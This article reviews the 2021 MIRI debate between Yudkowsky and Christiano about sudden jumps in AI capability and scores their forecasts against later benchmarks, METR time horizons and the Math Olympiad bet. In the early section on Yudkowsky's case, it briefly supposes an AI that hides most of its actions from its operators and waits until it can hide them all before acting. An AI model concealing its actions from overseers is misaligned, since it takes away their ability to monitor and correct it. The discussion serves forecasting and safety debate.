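# Yudkowsky's 2021 predictions of sudden AI capability jumps, compared with what happened

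## What Yudkowsky, Christiano and Ngo said in 2021

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of chat logs in which a small group of researchers argued about how artificial intelligence would develop and how suddenly it would become dangerous. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned for most of two decades that an AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo did much of the arguing against him. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and Ngo was a researcher at OpenAI. The conversations took place on Discord in the autumn of 2021, and MIRI began publishing the logs that November.

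Much of the argument concerned takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years. The underlying question was how often ordinary technical progress comes in jumps. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance worth several years of progress at the earlier rate on the same measure. A change of slope is a lasting rise in the rate of progress without one large step. People who expect gradual progress can accept many changes of slope.

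### The test in "Takeoff Speeds"

Christiano had set out the gradual view in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through it passage by passage, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records his comments and the debate that followed. Christiano's essay defines slow takeoff in testable terms, as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano put actual growth at 3 to 4%, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore far exceed every modern growth record.

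The test assumes that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy almost as much. Investors would also have a financial reason to build the weaker AI first. If it pays to spend a given sum on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have paid to spend half as much on one that could merely transform the world, and to collect the profits in between.

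Yudkowsky thought the test described a view he did not hold, that growth would leap from 3% to 3,000%. He expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so the change would never appear in economic statistics. He still clearly predicted that there would be no four-year doubling first.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sharp break

Yudkowsky first argued that an earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 insights that a later one needs and still have nowhere near 95% of its ability, or even 10% of its effect on the world. No cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before Bitcoin and carried a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not just slightly slower in flight than their successful plane. He granted that a historian can always find a precursor, but denied that it must have mattered much. He also argued that some thresholds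 depend on an AI's surroundings rather than on the AI itself. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before it acts.

Yudkowsky's main example was human evolution. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. Christiano had already argued in his essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness at science or engineering, whereas developers will push for usefulness at every stage, and whatever people push on directly tends to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows something about which minds are possible. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals had produced brains that could later build nuclear plants, with rather few genes added to an ape's. He inferred that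 some small change in a mind's design can open up a great many abilities at once. He called what such a change reaches the "core of generality", a compact set of mental abilities that, once present, works across almost all domains. He allowed that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small corrections, might follow a smoother path because it memorises shallow patterns in bulk, but he did not think anyone was entitled to assume it would.

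In his November log with Christiano, Yudkowsky added an argument about investment. Humans needed a great deal of general intelligence before they could build vehicles that outpaced a cheetah. An investor who cared only about speed would have kept funding better cheetah muscles until very late. The line of research that leads to dangerous AI could likewise look unprofitable beside ordinary robotics and attract little money. Christiano accepted most of the analogy but objected that it leaves out the designers. People design AI, so he cared about when AI would start to replace them in that work. He expected a mediocre version of such AI to be spectacularly valuable for research years before any version could take over the world.

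Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, to a nuclear pile. A pile's multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Over ten thousand generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the neutron population to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000, so a tiny change in the factor determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. By this analogy, a mediocre self-improver could appear a month, or an hour, before a great one. One reader objected that the analogy conflates two quantities, because in a pile the number of neutrons explodes but the amount of fissile material, which sets the factor, does not. The objection is a strong one, because Yudkowsky still had to show that AI research has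 such a threshold and that developers would cross it quickly.

In the last step of his argument, he explained why nobody would see the change coming in the economic figures. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. He also argued that laws that stop people from building houses would stop AI from building them. Useful systems might exist for years while regulation kept their effects out of gross domestic product (GDP), until one arrived that could ignore regulators.

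### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that AI would end up improving itself very fast, but he disputed how fast this would be at the start. He argued that if some system could "foom" (the debaters' word for explosive self-improvement) in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have begun with that one. He reasoned that AI is about as fast as human researchers when it overtakes them, so the first doublings after that should take something like a year.

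A reader of the logs proposed a simple equation in which the quality of AI, *x*, improves at the rate *h* + *rx*, where *h* is the human contribution and *r* is the efficiency of self-improvement. While *rx* is small compared with *h*, quality grows linearly, and later it grows exponentially. Starting from zero, the two contributions become equal after a time of (ln 2)/*r*, and from then on the rate of progress doubles every (ln 2)/*r*. So if it took years to reach the crossover, the next doubling takes years as well. Under this equation, the sudden jump Yudkowsky predicted would require *r* itself to rise sharply, which is what finding a core of generality would amount to. Christiano thought the equation understated the acceleration, because he expected each doubling to take less time than the last, going from a year to six months to three. Intervals that keep halving add up to a finite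 time, so his slow takeoff also ends in an explosion, but after a few years of obvious warning.

He expected steady progress until then because he thought giant jumps were rare on problems that many people were working on and slowly improving. Many people usually work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money, and AI close to transforming the world would be worth a fortune, so he did not expect it to be neglected enough for such a jump. He offered this as a tendency, and in comments on the log by Christiano and Yudkowsky he gave about 30% to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and perhaps 10 to 20% to the wilder kind of world that Yudkowsky had in mind. He also thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or could not, and then one day changed their minds.

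Another reader pointed out that the rule depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Heavier-than-air flight was an empty field when the Wright brothers entered it, but flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. A defender of the rule can therefore explain any surprise afterwards by defining the field narrowly enough that it looks empty. Christiano replied that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones and attract attention well before they overtake them, and that upsets without such warning account for a small share of technical progress.

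Yudkowsky also objected that the rule required a world without secrets, in which nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He argued that the Wright Flyer and the first atomic pile had both come from the edge of much larger fields. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied for Christiano in a later log by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. She said Christiano expected smoothness in measures that many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travel per mile. Hardly anyone had been competing on height flown, she said, and the first flight did little for travel for years. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that feedback from AI into AI research was already enough to explain a wild acceleration, and that an unprecedented leap in algorithms was unlikely to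 arrive at the same moment.

Christiano conceded less on regulation. He argued that factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment could all be improved, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse the improvements.

### Ngo's doubt about the concepts

Ngo questioned the ideas behind Yudkowsky's confidence, including recursive self-improvement and consequentialism. He doubted that either was precise enough to base predictions on. Consequentialism here means roughly that a mind chooses its actions by weighing how likely and how attractive their outcomes are. People do something vaguely like this, which Yudkowsky took as enough evidence for his purposes. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky then relied on the concept far more than that evidence could justify.

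Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended him by suggesting that a demand for new, checkable predictions suits a theory like Newtonian gravity much better than one like probability theory. That may be right, but if a framework is supported by how well it makes sense of known facts, outsiders have little to check when deciding whom to believe about the future. Ngo agreed with Christiano, though less strongly, that the scarcity of jumps in the history of other technologies shows how hard the world is to exploit, and he thought it also mattered how competitive innovation is.

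### AlphaGo in numbers

Yudkowsky's readiest recent example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Two months before that match, on the news that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote that it broke the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overrating the break. Later in the conversations, Christiano worked through the figures in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

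Christiano estimated that Go programs had gained about 200 points a year before DeepMind arrived, slightly less than one "stone", the unit of handicap in Go. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, close to what four more years at the old pace would have produced. DeepMind gained its large lead after that. Its final system, AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the earlier trend.

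Christiano then deducted at least two years because DeepMind had used more computing power during play, and made a further deduction because games that a program plays against itself exaggerate differences at the top of the scale. He had first allowed five or six years but ended at about ten, which he admitted was a lot more than five. That is a jump, and Yudkowsky was right about its size, although it came from the later system and not the one that had alarmed him in January 2016.

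They still disagreed about how to interpret AlphaGo. In the September log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano described it as the result of a field passing from individual programmers to a large laboratory. That explanation fits his rule, though he conceded that he did not know the history in much detail. Yudkowsky distrusted explanations made after the fact, because someone looking back can always find a graph on which the past seems orderly. He asked whether Christiano had predicted on record that AlphaGo would win, in line with the trend. Christiano cited an earlier research paper that he said had made the result easy to predict, but he produced no forecast of his own.

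Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. A reader checked and found that on the day before the first game, the forecast stood at 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Yudkowsky answered that both sites admit anyone, that he had meant superforecasters in particular, and that his memory might be false. He could point to one forecaster's comment in support. AlphaGo's success was surprising compared with earlier expectations. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that Go programs might need about another decade to beat the world champion. But by March 2016, when AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was public, most forecasters expected it to beat Lee.

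### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky raised a new example, EfficientZero. This program by academic researchers had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play. DeepMind's earlier MuZero had trained on 200 million frames, at face value 2,000 times as many, although Yudkowsky noted that MuZero had apparently reached higher scores. If EfficientZero's result was as large as it looked, he wrote, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" at the frontier of AI.

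The figure shrank within a day, when the independent writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a fairer comparison, a version of MuZero that reuses old frames, would need about four times as many samples to match EfficientZero. Christiano guessed that the two preceding years had brought a fourfold gain and then a twofold one, so another fourfold gain did not seem remarkable to him. Ngo asked why DeepMind, which regarded this kind of efficiency as part of the path to general AI, had left the gain for others to find. Christiano replied that learning an Atari game from two hours of play was a minor problem that DeepMind probably cared little about. DeepMind then published a similar result, and a contact there said the laboratory had tried the central trick earlier, before it was focusing on efficiency.

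Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the claim once the estimate fell to four. Yudkowsky agreed that he should have paused there, since a fourfold gain over two years is the normal speed of software improvement. Three weeks later he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", crediting him with having given the actual outcome the higher probability. The figure of four is Branwen's estimate from a graph, and the paper's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured the gap systematically.

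Yudkowsky qualified the concession by arguing that even jerky progress looks slow nearly all the time, so Christiano should win small points in most weeks and Yudkowsky larger ones every year or two. The logic is sound, but any later attempt to keep score requires a list of cases chosen in advance, because anyone who picks cases afterwards will remember the jumps. The two men did not settle on such a list.

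### What Yudkowsky declined to predict

Yudkowsky made few forecasts about the years before the catastrophe he expected. In a comment under the September log, he described his story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". His confident claims were about what happens once AI is well past human level. For the near term, he expected to extrapolate straight lines like any other careful forecaster. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new programming model, stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. He would be only mildly surprised if AI became a pretty big deal over the next ten years without reaching general intelligence. He also gave no date for doom. When Cotra took him to put the chance of it by 2030 above two thirds, Bensinger added a note that Yudkowsky had made no such prediction.

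To turn the disagreement into a bet, Cotra suggested taking a set of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure AI, and counting how many broke upward from their trends within two or three years. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said he was pessimistic about agreeing on terms. He believed that any trend that could be put on a benchmark would continue "at least on the next particular time", partly because developers aim at the benchmarks. Across a large set of benchmarks, he expected more upward breaks than Christiano's view implied. But he would not name which trend would break, and he suspected that he and Christiano would look at the same data and produce the same numbers.

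Yudkowsky did make some specific predictions. He expected AI to go from the bottom to the top of the human range on narrow tasks in less and less time, as he believed had happened between chess and Go. He and Christiano also disagreed about whether "Stack More Layers", their phrase for enlarging the same kind of network, would be enough, and they gave odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose, and he thought these predictions were too little from someone who kept saying that people like Christiano would be caught unprepared. He wrote that if their views really agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky should not say in five years that the world looked much as he had predicted.

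## Whether language models jumped or kept to trend

Cotra's proposal to count upward breaks on benchmarks never became a bet, but it still provides a test, since strong breaks would favour Yudkowsky. In September 2021 she gave most weight to breaks in how performance rises with model size, and Christiano agreed that any big break of this kind would be significant evidence. His view allowed some surprise, as he expected perhaps one innovation on any important task to be worth as much as making the model ten times larger. Even that innovation would account for a minority of the time the whole advance took.

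A jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The calculation extends the earlier trend to the date of the new result and divides the gap between them by the earlier yearly rate. If the best score on a test has risen five points a year and a new model scores 20 points above that trend, the jump is four years. Faster steady progress can produce the same gap without any jump. If the rate doubles to ten points a year, the score will be 20 points above the old trend after four years, although no model was far ahead of the one before it. Only the results in between show which happened. A jump can also be measured by how much larger a model of the old kind would need to be to match the new one.

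### Minerva and the MATH benchmark

The benchmark Cotra had in mind for a bet was MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems for school students that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2021. The best published score was then 6.9%. Hendrycks's team calculated that if accuracy kept rising with size as it had so far, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 40%, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3.

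At the end of June 2022, nine months after Cotra's suggestion, Google announced a model called Minerva that scored 50.3%. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had commissioned predictions for that date from professional forecasters. Their median was 12.7%, and they expected a score just over 50% only in June 2025, so Minerva came three years early. That is a jump, though a smaller one than the figure of about six and a half years that comes from dividing the 37.6-point gap between score and forecast by the 5.8 points they expected in the first year. Three years is the fairer figure because they had expected progress to speed up.

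Minerva departed further from the trend with model size. It was Google's existing language model PaLM with further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. PaLM scored 8.8% with 540 billion parameters, while a version of Minerva with 8 billion scored 14.1%. The extra training therefore raised the score more than a 67-fold increase in size did, well past the factor of ten that Christiano had allowed for. The full-sized Minerva scored 33.6% when it answered each problem once, and 50.3% when it answered many times and submitted the most common answer.

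Some of the surprise came from an out-of-date record, since an OpenAI model already on sale scored 19.1% when Google's researchers tested it. Few people had yet tried to train a large model for mathematics, so Christiano's rule about neglected problems could apply. But he had said he was happy to bet on any benchmark, so it is hard to exclude this one afterwards.

Steinhardt's forecasters predicted four benchmarks in all, the closest thing to the basket Cotra wanted. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, the best score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. The score for video recognition was slightly above its forecast, and the score for resistance to deliberately altered images was below its forecast. After one year, one result was far above its forecast, one was moderately above, and two were close.

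### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Before training finished, its researchers had predicted the model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They trained a series of small models and fitted the curve *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c* to their losses, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, *b* is negative, and *c* is a floor that no amount of computing removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately, even though none of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

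This does little to show which of the two men was right, because Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that he did not necessarily expect GPT-4 to beat the trend on perplexity, a measure derived from the loss. He committed himself further on the quality of output. After hearing a rumour that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3, he wrongly guessed that making models larger ("Stack More Layers") had stopped improving real output at about GPT-3's level. He added that a way to use much more computing power without a bigger model would be "very different - and unnerving". DeepMind published one in March 2022. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed its 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same computing budget because Chinchilla had trained on about four times as much text.

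Scores on individual skills changed much less evenly than the loss. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 solved 92% of a set of grade-school word problems, against 57% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On the AMC 12, an American school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150, double GPT-3.5's 30. On the easier AMC 10, GPT-4 scored 30, below GPT-3.5's 36. OpenAI also reported a reasoning test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

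Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on arithmetic stayed near zero across the smaller versions and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

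Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sharp jumps usually come from how the tests are scored. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will produce a correct answer 0.6% of the time. At 80% per digit, it will be correct 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. The score appears to jump even though accuracy per digit improves steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Christiano had already called the spikes in GPT-3's abilities basically measurement artefacts in 2021.

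The reply did not settle the matter. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, performance stays at chance until the model's loss falls below a certain level, and only then improves, even when answers are scored on a continuous scale. Users also need the whole answer to be right, so a sum with one wrong digit is no use to them. The remaining dispute is mostly practical, since researchers can predict the loss well in advance but often cannot say when a particular skill will become usable.

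### Reasoning models

The largest change since 2021 came with reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the American math Olympiad team, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% on the first attempt. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose from about 51% to 77%.

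OpenAI did not disclose the size of either model, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner comparison in January 2025. It took a finished network of 671 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the network for correct final answers. The network's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with no added parameters. DeepSeek later said the extra training for its full reasoning model, R1, cost about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the original network.

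By the test that Christiano accepted, this is significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because performance rose greatly at a fixed size. It is harder to estimate how many years of progress the gain represents, because earlier models had scored so low on the AIME that there was hardly any trend to extend. The improvement was also less sudden inside the laboratories than it looked to the public, who saw it arrive in a single release. DeepSeek's score climbed over thousands of training steps, and OpenAI's charts showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly as the company used more computing power for training and for each answer.

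### Stack More Layers

The way the gain came about favours Christiano's view. In 2021 both men thought GPT-3 did not really understand what was going on and expected later systems to do so. Yudkowsky expected this to take "a big architectural innovation, not Stack More Layers". Christiano thought more layers would suffice, perhaps with a change to the training loss, because predicting every next word is a noisy goal. In a comment he also mentioned simple ways of using more computing power at answer time, "nothing clever". Reinforcement learning on final answers is a change of training goal, and long reasoning is a simple use of computing power at answer time. In a log by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had already granted that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and he thought that view was close to Christiano's.

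Christiano was too cautious about the timing. He wrote that these methods would continuously improve theorem-proving and automated research but would not bring them to human level within five years. The Olympiad results show that AI improved at mathematics faster than he predicted.

Yudkowsky also predicted that "GPT-6 or its kin" would contain at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3. OpenAI stopped publishing the designs of its flagship models with GPT-4, so outsiders cannot check GPT-6 directly. The best evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss in 2025 and described it as building on the designs of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its main addition is mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of the network process each piece of text. Some Chinese developers have gone further and replaced many of the attention layers, which relate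 each word to the others, with substitutes that need less computation.

Whether this counts depends on how Yudkowsky rated possible innovations at the time. Christiano read out five and asked which were large. Yudkowsky was tempted to call mixture of experts small. He said a hundredfold increase in the length of text a model can take in at once would be a big change. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, and by 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million, nearly 500 times as many. He also thought random choices inside the network, trained by reinforcement, sounded large. Reasoning models do something related, but they make their choices in the text they write, and the network itself stays the same.

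Yudkowsky can therefore claim that his prediction came true as worded, but it could hardly have failed. Christiano pointed out during the exchange that, by these ratings, the field was already producing more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky had in mind a change that made a bigger difference to what the system could do than any seen between GPT-1 and GPT-3, and he admitted that this was hard to bet on. No published design contains an obvious candidate for such a change.

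### METR's time horizons

Models soon reach the ceiling of any single benchmark, so tracking progress over a longer period requires broader measures. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced one called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR timed experts on software and research tasks that took from seconds to many hours, and had models attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time to find where the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

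That trend has since become much steeper. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months. If it had kept doubling every seven months after March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The 27-hour figure is roughly 13 months ahead of that trend, and the lead built up over 20 months and many releases.

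The largest recent step between two models was also well short of several years of progress at the old rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that the horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is 1.26 doublings, or nearly nine months of progress at the old rate. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. Even the upper limit would be 3.7 doublings above Opus 4.5, or about 26 months of progress at the old rate.

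Cotra, who had by then joined METR, had predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March she thought this was much too low. The 27 hours reported in November was close to her original figure, though it was measured on different tasks. The measure needed longer tasks because, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained, the original ones mostly took human contractors eight hours or less.

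Most objections concern the level of the horizon more than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It could still be wrong if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

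A 50% success rate is also a low standard for real work. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, a March 2026 essay, points out that a chain of three six-hour tasks would usually fail. If each task has a 50% chance of success, all three would succeed only one time in eight. The essay acknowledges that METR's chart refutes the claim that progress had stalled.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections with figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. A projection that converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR time horizons gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. Because the comparison uses a projection, it cannot show that METR's own measurements are wrong by a similar factor,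 but it does suggest that success on tidy tasks carries over poorly to ordinary research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If Naam is right that horizons in real work are also growing more slowly, the case for a jump is even weaker.

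### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models even if nobody has run them on the same tests. The method does not assume that ability grows steadily over time or with computing power.

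Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data from this index, METR's horizons and two narrower indices, then checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the four measures, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. By that fit, reasoning models brought a step up in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others, although other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well. The fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

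Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which beat GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 and was ahead of the earlier trend. The best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is roughly four months of progress, or less than nine months at half that rate. Christiano conceded a jump of about ten years for Go, which would be a single step of 140 points on this scale. A three-year jump would be 42 points, about twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

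The index does count against Christiano's 2021 prediction about efficiency. He expected that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance would tend to fall by less than half each year, for self-improvement and other tasks alike. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed for the same score on the index falls about sixfold a year, halving every four or five months. Better methods have therefore contributed far more than he expected, but their gains are spread over many releases, so they look like a steep slope rather than a jump.

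All these calculations assume that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has this property, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of heat as the last. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* adds that combining tests may not help, because researchers tend to build similar kinds of test and the distortions need not cancel out. This seriously weakens any claim that progress has doubled in speed, since a modest stretching of the scale can bend a straight line. It matters less when looking for a jump, because the scale would have to be badly distorted between 169 and 174 to hide several years of progress in the four months between those scores.

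## The Mathematical Olympiad bet and other forecasts that can be scored

Yudkowsky and Christiano published different odds on one question about AI that has since been settled. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to attempt three problems, worth seven points each. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

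### How the bet arose

In November 2021, in the comments under one of the published logs, Christiano pressed Yudkowsky for any prediction. Yudkowsky guessed that he was more optimistic than Christiano about AI theorem proving, at least as a source of impressive demonstrations with no commercial use. Christiano replied that an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and an Olympiad win in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a win in 2024 at about 1%.

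Both men then settled on their final numbers rather casually. A reader mentioned that Metaculus gave a win by 2025 an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky doubled it to "at least 16%". Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, first said under 4%. He then looked through the exam papers from 2011 to 2020 and found that solving four of the six problems had earned gold more often than he remembered. Of those ten years, he thought a machine would probably have failed in four, but he could imagine it winning in two. He raised his figure to 8% within days, without any news about AI.

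Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final terms in February of that year. An AI built before the contest had to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8% and took Yudkowsky's figure as a flat 16%. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky offered no odds on that. To avoid later arguments about which problem was hardest, Christiano defined it as problem 6 by default. It would be problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. The rule is designed to avoid geometry because software could already solve much of it mechanically, while Christiano thought improvised combinatorics would be very hard for machines.

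### The contests of 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind came one point short of gold in July 2024. Its announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and scored 28 points. Even with another point, the attempt would have failed Christiano's terms because the systems took up to three days on some problems.

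AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule selected problem 3, which the systems did not solve. Even without that rule, the solution to problem 6 would not have counted against his forecast, because of the time limit.

A year later, on 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had achieved a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's account of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked the answers for OpenAI. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model, which also worked within the time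 limit. The Olympiad's own graders marked its answers. Both models scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

Before the contest, Christiano explained how he would judge such claims in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would give no partial credit and would not let a company run a hundred attempts and report the best, but he would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025. He later confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

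Neither company's AI solved problem 6. It was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so problem 6 was the hardest problem under the rule. Yudkowsky came out ahead on gold, but Christiano had given an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and that forecast held. Christiano had also guessed in 2021 that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems.

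The AI models were lucky in the problems set at the 2025 Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and the new models had no chance to show that they could match it. Epoch AI concluded that the advance was mainly in reliability, since each model submitted one answer per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs. Christiano had anticipated this kind of luck in 2022, when he argued that one of the four contests available would probably be fairly easy and that this possibility made up most of his 8%.

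*AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, July 2026) reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on that year's Mathematical Olympiad paper. Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was right by a margin of only one contest.

### What the bet was worth

A bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of one view over another. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result was log₂(16/8), or one bit, of evidence for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won, the result would have been log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits, of evidence for Christiano. Someone who had thought the two men equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, while someone who had favoured Christiano by nine to one should still favour him by nine to two.

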